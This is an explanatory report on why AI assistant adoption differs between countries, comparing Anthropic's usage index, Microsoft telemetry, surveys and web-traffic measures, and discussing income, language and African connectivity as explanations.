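# Why the use of AI assistants differs between countries

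## How AI use is measured and compared across countries

An AI assistant is a program such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude that answers requests in ordinary language and can carry out tasks. Assistants are one kind of generative AI, which produces text, code, images, audio or video on request, and most surveys ask about generative AI as a whole. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the use of assistants has spread quickly but very unevenly between countries. In *Measuring AI Diffusion*, Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated for Microsoft that 59.4% of people aged 15 to 64 in the United Arab Emirates were using AI tools in the first half of 2025, compared with 26.3% in the United States and 4.6% in Cambodia.

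Researchers have proposed many explanations for the gap but tested few of them, partly because AI use is hard to measure. Nobody has a register of AI users, so researchers estimate their number from company records, questionnaires and web traffic, and the results sometimes differ on which of two countries is ahead.

Some of the disagreement comes from mixing up adoption and intensity. Adoption is the share of people, workers or firms that use AI at all in a stated period, and intensity is how much they use it. If half the adults in one country ask one question a month, and a tenth of the adults in another work with an assistant all day, the first country has higher adoption, but the second has higher intensity and may well produce more conversations. Comparisons between countries usually use the working-age population, people aged 15 to 64, as the base.

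### What a user needs first

People need electricity, a device and an internet connection to use an AI assistant. Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) estimated that nearly four billion people lack these basics. A later edition, *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), gives the share of people who meet each successive requirement and the share who use generative AI. In the Global North, roughly the richer countries, 98.1% of people have electricity, 90.1% use the internet, 70.1% have basic digital skills and 27.5% use generative AI. The corresponding figures for the Global South are 88.9%, 65.7%, 48.2% and 15.4%.

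Dividing the last figure in each chain by the one before it gives about 39% for the North and 32% for the South, a much smaller gap than in the raw AI figures. These percentages are rough because the AI figure covers people aged 15 to 64 and the others cover everybody. The calculation places much of the gap at the earlier steps in the chain, but it does not show that getting connected leads someone to use AI, since people with connections and skills also tend to have more money, more schooling and different jobs.

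People with internet access may still have no AI assistant available to them. Anthropic, for example, does not offer Claude in every country, and some governments block foreign services. The assistant must also work well in the user's language. Microsoft reports that use in South Korea rose after OpenAI released a model that was substantially better in Korean.

People need a reason to use AI assistants, and for many the reason is work. Economists use "occupational exposure" to mean how much current AI could speed up an occupation's tasks, whether or not anyone uses it for them. Exposure is high for programmers and low for roofers. A country with many highly exposed jobs can still have few AI users.

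### One company's records: the Anthropic AI Usage Index

Anthropic can see where its own traffic comes from. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, drew a random sample of one million Claude conversations from 4 to 11 August 2025, located each by its internet address, and compared countries by means of a new ratio, the Anthropic AI Usage Index (AUI):

AUI = (country's share of Claude use) ÷ (country's share of the working-age population)

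An AUI of 1 means that a country's share of conversations equals its share of the counted working-age population. The United States had 21.6% of the conversations and an AUI of 3.62, so it must have had about 6.0% of that population (21.6 ÷ 3.62).

The United States has about 220 million of the world's 5.3 billion people aged 15 to 64, a little over 4%, so a 6% share is too high for the world as a whole. If 220 million people make up 6%, the total is only about 3.7 billion, which leaves out about 1.6 billion. The countries most likely to be excluded are those where Anthropic does not offer Claude, which Appel and colleagues shade separately on their map. China alone, with roughly 975 million people of working age, would account for more than half of the gap. Territories without usable population figures are also excluded, but they are tiny.

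The omission lowers every country's index by the same proportion, about 30%, so it doesn't change the ranking. It does mean that an index of 1 is the average for the countries counted rather than for the world.

A bigger problem is that the AUI counts conversations, not people. One programmer who opens thirty conversations a week counts as much as thirty people who open one each, so the index mixes how many people use Claude with how often they use it. It also covers only one company's product, whose use leans toward technical work, with computing and mathematical tasks making up 36% of the total. The sample includes the free and Pro versions of Claude's website and app, but not the programs that businesses build on the model. Because Appel and colleagues excluded traffic from VPNs, which hide a user's location, people who rely on them aren't counted.

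Unusual traffic can also affect the figures. Utah scored 3.78 on the American version of the index, compared with California's 2.13, but a notable part of Utah's use looked to the researchers like coordinated abuse. They ran checks and concluded that it did not account for their results. A random sample also includes few conversations from small countries, so the published ranking covers only countries with at least 200 conversations in the sample.

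### Microsoft's telemetry, scaled up

Telemetry is usage data that software or devices send automatically to the company that made them. Windows computers send Microsoft a good deal of it, including visits to the sites of other firms' assistants, and this gives Microsoft a wider view than Anthropic has. Misra and colleagues turn it into the AI user share, an estimate of the percentage of a country's working-age population that used a generative AI product in a period:

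AI user share = (% of Microsoft users who use AI) × (% of population with a desktop device) × (mobile scaling factor)

Only the first term is close to an observation. Misra and colleagues take Windows users with at least 90 minutes of use a month and check whether they visited any of 19 services, from ChatGPT and Claude to China's ERNIE Bot and Russia's GigaChat. People can refuse to send this data, and in parts of Europe the vast majority do. Where the consent rate is below the world average, the researchers blend the country's own figure with the global one, giving the global figure more weight the lower the consent. For example, if a country has half the average consent rate and 40% of its observed users use AI, while the global figure is 20%, its blended figure is 30%. The blending steadies noisy estimates but also shrinks real differences between countries.

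For the second term, the researchers count active Windows devices, divide by Windows' market share to estimate the total number of devices, and divide again by the working-age population. They then rescale the result so that the country with the fewest devices per working-age person gets 0.1 and a country at the 90th percentile gets 1. The floor of 0.1 keeps the estimates for the poorest countries from falling close to zero, but it also makes those estimates depend partly on a chosen constant.

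The third step adds phone use and relies on stronger assumptions than the earlier steps. Misra and colleagues assume that AI use divides between phones and computers as ordinary web traffic does, and that people's use of AI on one device is independent of their use on the other. If 20% of a population use AI on a computer and 25% on a phone, the estimated overlap is 5% and the total is 40%. The researchers acknowledge that people who use AI on one device are probably more likely to use it on the other, which would make the overlap larger and the true total smaller. In countries where most people go online by phone, most of the estimate depends on this step.

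Microsoft has its own estimate of AI use for 111 of the 147 economies it covers. It has too little data for the other 36, so it gives them the average of their region. Nigeria, Ghana, Niger, Mali and Sierra Leone therefore all stand at 8.71%, and Burundi, Eritrea and Ethiopia all stand at 6.37%. The full table also expresses each figure as a percentage of people with internet access. On that measure Burundi reaches 55%, well above Norway's 46%, because a regional average has been divided by Burundi's own very low rate of access. Misra and colleagues use only the 111 economies when they draw conclusions about connected populations. Correlating the user share with income or connectivity across the whole table would count some regional averages many times.

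Misra and colleagues also warn that data is limited for Russia, Iran and, to some extent, China. Researchers also dispute the number of users in China for other reasons.

### Asking people, workers and firms

Surveys ask people directly whether they use AI, so the results don't need scaling. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, asked people aged 16 to 74 whether they had used generative AI in the previous three months, and in 2025 just under 33% had. *How people are using GenAI chatbots* (Mollins, Descubes and colleagues, 2026) points out that some respondents may count the AI summary above Google results, which other measures leave out. Statistical offices can weight a sample to match the population by age and sex, which a software company can hardly do with its logs. But survey results arrive slowly, people misremember, and few poor countries run comparable surveys.

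Surveys of workers and surveys of firms can give very different figures for the same country. Appel and colleagues cite both kinds for the United States in 2025. Gallup found that 40% of employees used AI at work, while the Census Bureau found that 9.7% of firms had used it in the previous two weeks. These figures are compatible. Most firms are small, and a very large employer counts once in the Census figure however many of its staff use AI. Employees can also use an assistant on their own account without the person who fills in the firm's form knowing. The Census Bureau also asks only about AI used in producing goods and services, though its examples of AI include older techniques such as voice recognition.

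Estimates of business use vary just as widely. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census data with two other sources. In a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function, but more than a third of the respondents worked for organisations with revenue above a billion dollars. Ramp, a payments company, found that 55.9% of the American businesses in its sample paid for an AI product in September 2026. Comparing a survey of firms in one country with a survey of workers in another doesn't show which country uses AI more, and even two surveys of firms may not be comparable if different kinds of firms answered.

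### Web traffic

The last approach is to count visitors. Mollins and colleagues, writing for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, used estimates from the analytics company Similarweb of how many people visit the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites each month. They counted each person once, even if that person visited more than one of the sites, and divided the count by the country's total population. The average over the countries they cover rose from about 18% in January 2025 to 28% a year later.

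Web traffic data provides monthly figures for dozens of countries without a questionnaire, but it misses people who use only the phone app and assistants built into other software. Similarweb's figures are also estimates, based largely on a panel of internet users. DataReportal's *Digital 2026* warns that visitor counts need careful reading. Similarweb recorded close to 500 million "device identities" on ChatGPT's website in August 2025 and more than 550 million people a month on the mobile app, but the two figures can't simply be added because an unknown number of people use both. In very small countries, a handful of heavy users can distort the result. World Bank researchers who ranked economies by ChatGPT traffic per internet user found Brunei, Suriname and St Kitts and Nevis at the top, which Misra and colleagues attribute to such outliers.

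Mollins and colleagues report that, across countries, their web measure has a correlation of 0.78 with Microsoft's measure and 0.63 with Eurostat's. They consider this reassuring, and the measures do agree well enough to tell high-use countries from low-use ones. But a correlation of 0.63 means that one measure accounts for about 40% of the variation in the other, so countries ranked close together on one measure can easily change places on the other. The measures disagree partly because they define use over different periods. In this comparison, Eurostat counts anyone who used AI at least once in three months, Microsoft counts anyone who did so in six, and the web measure averages over single months.

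### France and the United States

Even countries with very different scores on one measure can rank in the opposite order on another. The United States is well ahead of France in Claude use, with an AUI of 3.62 against 1.94. But in Microsoft's figures for early 2026, France is well ahead, with 47.8% of its working-age population using generative AI against 31.3% in the United States. Different dates do not explain the reversal, since Microsoft's figures already had France ahead by 40.9% to 26.3% in mid-2025, shortly before Anthropic drew its sample.

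Both can be true, because Claude conversations per person are a product of three things:

Claude conversations per person = (share of people who use any assistant) × (share of those who use Claude) × (conversations per Claude user)

Microsoft estimates only the first factor. If its 2025 figures are right, that factor is about 0.64 times as large in the United States as in France. The American AUI is nearly 1.9 times the French one, so the other two factors combined must be about 2.9 times as large in the United States. This could be because Claude has a larger share of the American market, because its American users each use it more, or both. The two indices are not enough to separate these effects.

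Measurement error may explain part of the reversal. Microsoft observes Windows machines and assumes that people on other systems behave alike, so its method understates AI use in the United States if American Mac owners use AI more than American Windows owners do. The blending with a global average is a less likely cause, since it would normally lower the estimate for a high-use country like France. There is little reason to attribute the whole reversal to error, because the difference in what the two companies count is enough to produce it. Whether Americans "use AI more" than the French depends on whether one compares the number of users or the amount of Claude use, and an explanation that fits one ranking may not fit the other.

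### The world in 2026

Only Microsoft's measure, among these, regularly includes a worldwide total. Its report for the second quarter of 2026 came out on 21 September and covers 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). The last row below comes from IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news summary of that report, and the earlier rows come from Microsoft. The last two columns are calculated by subtraction and division.

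| Period | World | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | North ÷ South |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 15.1% | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The world has 5.3 billion people of working age, and 18.8% of them is about one billion. DataReportal used the audiences of individual platforms to reach a total of the same order of magnitude.

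Microsoft describes the divide in AI use between North and South as widening. The gap has grown in percentage points, but the ratio has barely changed. People in the North were about 1.75 times as likely as people in the South to use AI at the start of the series and 1.78 times as likely at the end. AI use is growing at a similar rate in both regions from different starting points.

Individual countries differ far more than the two averages do. The United Arab Emirates reached 73.3% in the second quarter, according to a September 2026 report by the Thai news agency สำนักข่าวอินโฟเควสท์ on Microsoft's figures. France rose to fourth place with 49.6% (Rakt, 2026, *La France vient de progresser sur le classement mondial de l'IA*), while the United States stayed 21st with 33.0%.

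### Five proposed explanations

Claude use per person rises with national income, but this correlation does not explain how income would affect use. Appel and colleagues proposed five factors that might explain the pattern but did not test them. Tests could provide three levels of evidence. The weakest would show only that a factor is correlated with use across countries. Stronger evidence would show that the factor statistically accounts for a gap in use, meaning that the gap shrinks when researchers compare like with like. When countries differ in their mix of workers, jobs and firms, economists call the part of the gap that disappears in this comparison the composition effect. The strongest evidence would show that changing the factor changes use, which requires an experiment or something close to one, such as a sudden ban.

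Digital infrastructure is the first of the five factors. People in high-use countries typically have the reliable internet and access to cloud computing that assistants depend on. This factor is the most obvious of the five and probably the most limited, since it can explain the difference in use between Norway and Niger but hardly the difference between France and the United States.

Another possible explanation is economic structure. Claude suits knowledge work, which is done mainly with information and includes programming, analysis, teaching, law and administration. Rich countries have more of this work; that is, their workers have higher occupational exposure. If this fully explained the national gap, a French lawyer and an Indonesian lawyer would use AI about equally, and the gap would be a composition effect.

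Regulation, the third proposal, covers both how actively governments encourage AI and how heavily they restrict it. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) links the leading countries' position to early investment in infrastructure, skills and government use of AI. But this is weak evidence that such investment increases AI use unless we also know which countries did the same and remained in the middle of the rankings.

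Appel and colleagues use "awareness and access" to mean that people in countries with closer ties to Silicon Valley and to AI research communities may know more about Claude and have easier access to it. This proposal fits a single company's product better than AI assistants in general. Someone in Lyon who has never heard of Claude may use ChatGPT every day. Such a person would lower France's AUI without lowering its AI user share.

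The fifth is trust. Opinion surveys show that trust in AI differs widely between countries. People who trust AI may use it more, but it is equally plausible that people come to trust an assistant by using it every day. A survey taken at one moment cannot show which effect is at work.

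## Income and AI use across 150 countries

Rich countries use Claude far more than poor ones, and regularly enough that a single line describes most of the pattern. Appel and colleagues fitted that line to their August 2025 sample. The sample contained conversations from more than 150 countries, but they used only the 114 that met the same minimum of 200 conversations as their ranking. They compared each country's AUI, which measures Claude use per person, with its gross domestic product (GDP) per person of working age. On logarithmic scales, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, the best-fitting line had a slope of 0.69. In ordinary units:

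AUI = constant × (GDP per working-age person)^0.69

Economists call the exponent an elasticity. A country with 1% more income has about 0.7% more Claude use per person. A country twice as rich has 1.6 times the use (2^0.69), and a country ten times as rich has about five times the use (10^0.69). Because the exponent is below 1, use rises more slowly than income, so the country that is ten times as rich has only about half as many conversations per dollar of GDP.

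Income accounts for 71% of the variation in use on the logarithmic scale. That is a close fit for one variable, but it leaves room for large exceptions. Georgia and Ireland had nearly the same AUI, 2.19 and 2.26, although Irish GDP per person is more than ten times as high. (Foreign companies' profits inflate Irish GDP, but not by nearly enough to close the gap.)

The cut-off of 200 conversations probably makes the regression line a little too flat, because it excludes small poor countries unless their use is unusually high for their income. Malta, with an AUI of 2.83, reached the cut-off with fewer than 400,000 people of working age, but a country with an AUI of 0.1 would need more than seven million.

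The gap in use between richer and poorer countries extends beyond Claude. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) cites a finding by Liu and Wang that low-income countries accounted for less than 1% of visits to generative AI websites in March 2024. Roughly 9% of the world's people live in those countries, so visits per person there were at most about a ninth of the world average.

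### Are low-use countries catching up?

Anthropic (2026) repeated the regression in *Economic primitives*, published in January, with a million conversations from 13 to 20 November 2025, and again found an elasticity of 0.7. Comparing the two samples, Anthropic found no sign that low-use countries were catching up or that high-use countries were pulling away. Use could still have been growing in every country, because the AUI is a ratio of shares, and a country keeps the same score only if its use grows about as fast as Claude's total.

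Three months later the gap had widened slightly. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), which covers 5 to 12 February 2026, reports that the 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48% of population-adjusted use, up from 45%. That measure treats all countries as if they had equal populations, so Malta counts as much as India. The Gini coefficient also rose. It is 0 when every country has the same use per person and approaches 1 when one country has all the use.

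Some of this change may be seasonal. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude conversations between November and February, and Anthropic attributes part of the fall to students being on winter break. Coursework accounts for more of the use in poorer countries, so school holidays there could lower their share for only a few weeks. Two comparisons over six months are also weak evidence of a trend.

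*Cadences*, Anthropic's June edition (Anthropic, 2026), is mainly about other subjects, such as the hours at which people use Claude, but the country ranking had changed by then. *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Australia had reached first place, with more than six times the use its population would predict. In August 2025 its AUI had been 4.10, well behind Israel's 7.00. Australian incomes did not rise by about half in less than a year, as the index did, so other factors raised it, possibly including Anthropic's new way of sampling conversations.

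### The dispute over middle-income countries

A single line fitted to all countries may hide differences between groups of them. *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* (Strauss, 2026) divides the 114 countries in Anthropic's data into thirds by income and fits a separate line to each third. The last column below is calculated from the slopes of those lines.

| Countries | Number | Slope | Use in a country twice as rich |
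|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest third | 38 | 0.76 | 1.7 times |
| Middle third | 38 | 0.44 | 1.4 times |
| Richest third | 38 | 0.63 | 1.5 times |
| All | 114 | 0.69 | 1.6 times |

Strauss concludes that income is a weak predictor of Claude use in the middle group of countries, which runs from South Africa (about $9,300 per working-age person) to Poland (about $38,200).

AI use can rise steeply with income worldwide but not rise at all within one income group, because the worldwide slope depends mostly on differences between groups. Suppose that poor countries average $3,000 per person and an AUI of 0.2, middle-income countries $18,000 and 0.7, and rich countries $80,000 and 2.0. A line through those three points has a slope of 0.7. The slope would be about the same even if every middle-income country had an AUI of exactly 0.7, whether its income was $10,000 or $35,000. Anyone who used the worldwide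 line to compare South Africa with Poland would then expect a difference in AUI that did not exist.

Strauss's numbers fit that explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that the slope is the same in all countries. In a companion piece, *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026), he reran the analysis on the November data and again found a slope of 0.44 in the middle group, with income explaining about 17% of the variation among 37 countries. These figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.8, so the relation is probably not zero and could well be as steep as the worldwide 0.69. Strauss's claim that the relation largely evaporates is therefore too strong.

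Most of the drop from 71% worldwide to Strauss's 17% for middle-income countries would occur even if nothing were different about those countries. If countries are spread evenly along the logarithmic income scale, the variance of income within each third of the scale is a ninth of the variance across the whole scale. The scatter around the line, which comes from language, prices and everything else, stays the same size. Income's share of the variation then falls to about 21%, not far above Strauss's 17%, since (71 ÷ 9) ÷ (71 ÷ 9 + 29) is 0.21.

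He also argues that Anthropic's estimate is too confident. Using a method that gives each group its own slope but pulls the three towards a common value, he widens the interval for the worldwide slope from 0.61–0.77 to 0.33–0.74, which still contains 0.69. He is wrong to criticise Anthropic for not removing the Seychelles as an obvious outlier. Anthropic states in a footnote that it excluded the country because much of its traffic was abusive.

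Strauss draws two further conclusions that his regressions can't support. The first is that middle-income countries use AI "beyond what their wealth would predict". The flat slope means that richer members of the group use Claude only a little more than poorer members, but the group as a whole could still lie above or below the worldwide line. The second is that education, English and infrastructure drive use in these countries, so governments can raise it without waiting for growth. That may be true, but he included none of those factors in his analysis. He is more careful in the companion piece, where he allows that some of these countries may simply prefer ChatGPT.

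Strauss writes that much of the world's population lives in middle-income countries. That is true of the World Bank's middle-income category, but his middle third leaves out the three most populous countries in that category. China is missing because Anthropic has no data for it, and India and Indonesia fall into his poorest third.

On this evidence, Anthropic's line is a fair summary across countries from the poorest to the richest, but in every income group it is a poor basis for comparing two countries of similar income. In the richest third, Strauss notes, Israel uses Claude about three times as much as its income predicts, while the Gulf states use it less than predicted.

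Strauss makes a stronger case about the consequences of the gap. Anthropic has compared the spread of Claude with electrification and the combustion engine, which brought both rapid growth and a wide divergence in living standards, and the *Financial Times* reported the January figures under a headline about deepening inequality. Strauss objects that a regression of use on income doesn't estimate AI's effect on productivity or wages, so a country could use Claude heavily and gain little from it. His own comparison of the August and November samples doesn't show which countries will catch up either. Claude use grew by 26% in the median rich country, 22% in the median poor one and 14% in the median middle-income one, which fits poorly with his suggestion that middle-income countries give a reason to expect convergence.

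### Schoolwork in poorer countries, leisure in richer ones

People in different countries also use assistants for different things, which gives some indication of who the users are. Daepp and Slaughter studied conversations with Bing Copilot, a free Microsoft chatbot, from April to September 2024. To focus on regular users, they included only people with at least five conversations. They sampled up to 250 users from each country and up to 20 conversations from each user, for a total of 54,841 users and 686,722 conversations in 227 countries and territories.

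A language model then classified each conversation as schooling, paid work, household tasks, personal care or leisure. It first summarised all of the user's sampled conversations, because a question about photosynthesis is easier to recognise as homework when the same person has also asked for help with an essay. On a test set, the model's labels matched those of one of two human reviewers 73.8% of the time, compared with 69.8% between the two reviewers.

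In two-thirds of the countries, most users used AI mainly for schoolwork. The share who did so tended to be higher in poorer countries. Its rank correlation with income was −0.64, where −1 would mean that the poorer of any two countries always had the higher share. Leisure was more often the main purpose in richer countries (0.69), and paid work was somewhat more often the main purpose in poorer ones (−0.38).

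Anthropic's January report found the same patterns as the Copilot data for schoolwork and personal use, but it found that work makes up a larger share of Claude use in richer countries. Claude and Copilot may attract different people. Daepp and Slaughter suggest that people who use AI for paid work may have switched to paid assistants where they could afford them, so their use no longer appears in a free chatbot's records. If so, Copilot's figures understate work use in rich countries.

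The study offers two other explanations for the pattern. Students may be among the first to take up AI everywhere, and so would make up most users where adoption is at an early stage. Or people in poorer countries may have more use for a tutor. The study is descriptive, so it can't show which explanation is right. If the first is, leisure use should grow in poorer countries as adoption spreads, whereas the second implies that the difference would last.

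Neither explanation requires AI to be less useful to people in poorer countries who already have it. In Anthropic's spring 2026 survey, linked to the usage records of about 9,700 Claude users, people in high-income countries estimated that AI could do a smaller share of their work than people elsewhere did, by about ten percentage points. The survey reached only regular Claude users, nearly a third of them in computing and mathematical jobs, so it doesn't show how useful a farmer or a shopkeeper would find an assistant.

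Daepp and Slaughter also found that in Europe and the Americas, the share of Copilot users who wrote to it mainly in English was generally smaller than the share of the population that knows English. In Africa and in Asia and Oceania, it was generally larger. They compared how often people used each language with how well 15 language models had done in it on MMLU-ProX, a multilingual test of knowledge and reasoning. Most languages in which the models scored below about 65%, including one as widely spoken as Arabic, were used less than a hundredth as much as English. Above that score, use rose with performance. The models' average score was 64.6% for the languages of Europe and the Americas, 58.1% for those of Asia and Oceania, and 41.3% for the five African languages tested.

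People may well have switched to English because the chatbot was poor in their own language. But the first Africans to use a chatbot regularly were probably more educated than their neighbours and more likely to know English, which would produce the same excess of English even if the model worked perfectly in every language. Models also do well mostly in the languages of rich, well-connected countries with a lot of text online. They have improved in many languages since 2024, so the threshold may have moved.

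### Income as a stand-in for other causes

Income can affect AI use directly, because a subscription at the same dollar price takes a much larger share of a Nigerian's income than of an American's. But rich countries also have better internet connections, more schooling, more office work and languages that models handle well, and these could produce much the same relationship between income and use even if every assistant were free. Anthropic says in its January report that it doesn't know whether income and education drive use or only reflect other conditions that do. The reverse explanation, that AI use made some countries richer, is easier to dismiss because the income gaps are far older than AI assistants.

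The usual remedy is to put several traits into one regression, which in effect compares countries that differ in one trait but are alike in the others, and there are few such countries. If, for example, internet access has a correlation of 0.9 with income, then 81% of the variation in access (0.9 squared) coincides with variation in income, which leaves only 19% for estimating the separate effect of access. In that case, 114 countries provide about as much information about this effect as 22 countries in which access and income were unrelated. Using 150 countries raises the number only to about 28, and adding schooling, jobs and language to the regression lowers it again. Neighbouring countries also share languages, histories and trading partners, so they are not fully independent evidence.

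Such adjustments can make a large difference, as in the case of language. Daepp and Slaughter cite work by Misra and colleagues in which countries whose languages are common in AI training data had about twice the adoption of other countries. After the researchers adjusted for demographics, economic advantage and internet access, adoption in the countries with less common languages was 20% lower than expected, so most of the raw gap overlapped with those other traits. The remaining 20% gap is stronger evidence for an effect of language than the raw gap, but it could still reflect something the researchers did not measure.

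Poor measurement is a further problem. When two traits are correlated, the one measured better tends to get the larger coefficient in a regression, and statistical offices measure GDP more consistently than they measure skill. Across American states, Anthropic found that education was associated with higher Claude use, but not after controlling for GDP and other factors. Anthropic measured education by having Claude estimate how many years of schooling a person would need to understand users' prompts, which reveals little about the schools in their state. Strauss cites Anthropic's similar finding across countries to support investing in education, but such a measure does not justify that conclusion.

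Researchers have to decide whether to control for traits that income helps to create, such as internet access, and more data would not settle the choice. Richer countries can afford better networks, and better networks may make countries richer. Controlling for internet access removes part of the effect of income, while leaving it out credits income with whatever access would have done anyway. The right choice depends on whether one wants to know what would happen if a country grew richer or if it only expanded its network. Data from a single point in time cannot answer either question without further assumptions.

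Countries without the usual combination of traits are more informative. Kuwait is rich and almost everyone there is online, yet its AUI was no higher than 0.36, in the same tier as Ghana and Rwanda. Wealth and internet access are evidently not enough to produce heavy use of Claude. They may still be enough to produce heavy use of AI in general, since the United Arab Emirates, another Gulf state, leads Microsoft's ranking, and Kuwaitis may use other assistants.

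## Sub-Saharan Africa: electricity, internet access and cloud computing

If poor infrastructure explains low AI use anywhere, it should in Sub-Saharan Africa. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*, a summary of its October 2026 regional reports, reports that about 900 million people there are offline. The region has 18% of the world's population, or roughly 1.5 billion people, so about six in ten are offline. Microsoft also has less data on this region than on any other. Of the 36 economies to which it assigns a regional average, 29 are in the region, including its two most populous countries, Nigeria and Ethiopia.

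### Losses along the chain

A person needs electricity, a device, an affordable connection and digital skills to use an AI assistant. Some people drop out at each of these steps, and the losses multiply. If four in five of the people who reach each step clear it, 41% of the population clears all four (0.8^4). If a third of that group uses AI, 14% of the population uses AI.

The table below rearranges Microsoft's published figures for early 2026 so that each step includes only the people who passed the previous one. Microsoft does not include devices as a separate step.

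| Step | Global North | Global South | North ÷ South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have electricity | 98% | 89% | 1.10 |
| Use the internet, of those with electricity | 92% | 74% | 1.24 |
| Have basic digital skills, of those online | 78% | 73% | 1.06 |
| Use AI, of those with the skills | 39% | 32% | 1.23 |
| All steps together | 27.5% | 15.4% | 1.79 |

The ratios in the last column multiply to 1.79. On a logarithmic scale, electricity and internet access together account for a little over half the gap, digital skills for a tenth, and AI use among people with those skills for about a third.

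Conditions vary widely within Sub-Saharan Africa. About half of Zambians have electricity, as do about three quarters of Kenyans and nearly nine in ten South Africans. Misra and colleagues give AI use as a share of working-age people and as a share of people online. Dividing the first by the second gives the share of working-age people who are online. The table's last column comes from Microsoft's later report.

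| Country | People online | AI use, first half of 2025 | AI use among people online | AI use, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | 35% | 6.0% | 17.2% | 7.2% |
| Kenya | 36% | 7.8% | 21.7% | 8.7% |
| Zambia | 34% | 11.7% | 34.1% | 13.1% |
| Botswana | 82% | 12.8% | 15.7% | 14.8% |
| South Africa | 77% | 19.3% | 25.3% | 23.1% |
| United States | 94% | 26.3% | 28.0% | 31.3% |

In Kenya, three quarters of people have electricity. The number online is just under half the number with electricity, and just over a fifth of those online use AI, which is about 8% of the population. People without electricity at home can still be online, since they often charge their phones elsewhere.

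Most people in sub-Saharan Africa who are offline live within range of mobile broadband. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, has estimated that about six in ten people in the region have coverage but do not use it, while little more than one in ten live out of range. Price is one reason people with coverage stay offline. The GSMA estimates that the cheapest phone that can go online costs the poorest fifth of people most of a month's income, and data costs extra.

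### AI use among people who are online

Misra and colleagues looked at the 15 least connected of the 111 economies with individual estimates. On average, 9% of working-age people in those 15 used AI, compared with 17% across all 111. But among people online, the average was 23% in the 15 and 20% in the other countries. The researchers conclude that the main barrier in these countries is access, rather than a lack of demand among people already online.

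Adjusting for internet access closes less of the gap in AI use when the Global North and South are each taken as a whole. In early 2026, AI users amounted to about 30.5% of internet users in the North and 23.4% in the South. The adjustment reduces the gap from 12.1 percentage points to 7.1, which leaves nearly three fifths of it.

The two results differ because Misra and colleagues count each country once, while the totals give populous countries more weight. China, India and Indonesia dominate the Southern total. Most of their people are already online, but only 16% to 20% of those online used AI in 2025. Lack of access explains much more of Kenya's gap with the United States, which was 18.4 percentage points among all working-age people but 6.4 points, about a third as large, among people online.

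Even the Kenyan figure probably overstates the role of access. Misra and colleagues divided AI use among people aged 15 to 64 by internet use in the whole population. Kenya's population includes many children, who go online less than adults do. If half of working-age Kenyans are online, rather than 36%, about 16% of those online use AI, not 22%. Microsoft's minimum value for device access also raises the estimates for countries with few computers, and dividing by a small online population magnifies any error.

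Zambia and Botswana show how large these problems may be. Nearly the same share of people use AI in both countries, although the share of people online is more than twice as high in Botswana. If the figures are right, Zambian internet users are twice as likely to use AI as those in Botswana, and more likely to use it than Americans. Zambians who are online may well be an unusually educated and wealthy minority, but measurement error would produce the same pattern.

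Across the 12 countries in the region with estimates of their own, the share of people online has a correlation of about 0.75 with AI use. This is weaker evidence than it looks because Microsoft's formula for AI use includes computer ownership, so countries with few computers get a low figure from the formula itself.

Surveys can give the opposite impression. *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a survey in which 97.5% of online adults in Kenya said they had used an AI tool in the past month. It contrasts this with another report's figure of 8.7%, which matches Microsoft's. If 36% of Kenyans are online, the survey result corresponds to about 35% of the population, still four times Microsoft's figure. Surveys of online adults tend to reach people who are online often, which pushes the result up. Microsoft's estimate of phone use may miss many Kenyans.

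### What better connections would change

If Kenya reached the American level of internet use and the new users took up AI at the same rate as those already online, about 20% of working-age Kenyans would use it. If the new users took it up at half that rate, 14% would. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that newly connected people may have weaker digital skills or poorer connections than early adopters, which favours the lower estimate.

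An experiment could settle this by lowering data prices in some districts and comparing AI use there with use elsewhere. The well-known causal evidence is about the internet in general. In a 2019 study, the economists Jonas Hjort and Jonas Poulsen used data from 12 African countries to compare places connected to the land cable network with unconnected places, before and after undersea cables brought faster internet to the coast. They found that employment rose in the connected places, mainly in skilled jobs. The cables arrived years before AI assistants existed, so the study can't show how many people would use one. But its findings suggest that faster internet may increase AI use indirectly, by adding skilled jobs, where AI is most useful.

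Reuters' *AI could lift Sub-Saharan Africa economy 4% if power, internet improve* (2026) describes a paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which estimates that AI could add about 4% to the region's economy over a decade if electricity, internet access and digital skills improve, and almost nothing if they don't. The paper forecasts economic output and does not measure how these improvements would affect AI use.

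### Cloud computing for users and for firms

People can use an AI assistant through a browser without a data centre nearby, because the assistant runs on the provider's computers, often on another continent, and only the question and the answer cross the network. A page of text is a few kilobytes, much smaller than a photograph. Data travels from Nairobi to Europe and back in a fraction of a second, while the assistant may need several seconds to write its answer. Voice and video need faster connections.

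Firms that build AI into their own systems have more reasons to want computing close by. Delays matter more when a system calls a model many times to complete one task, or talks with customers by phone. Some firms must also keep data in the country. Rwanda's data-protection law, for example, requires firms to store personal data in Rwanda unless they have permission to store it abroad. Many firms rent computing from a cloud region, a group of data centres from which a provider such as Amazon or Microsoft serves customers. Cloud providers usually want an international payment card, but many small Kenyan firms do business through mobile money.

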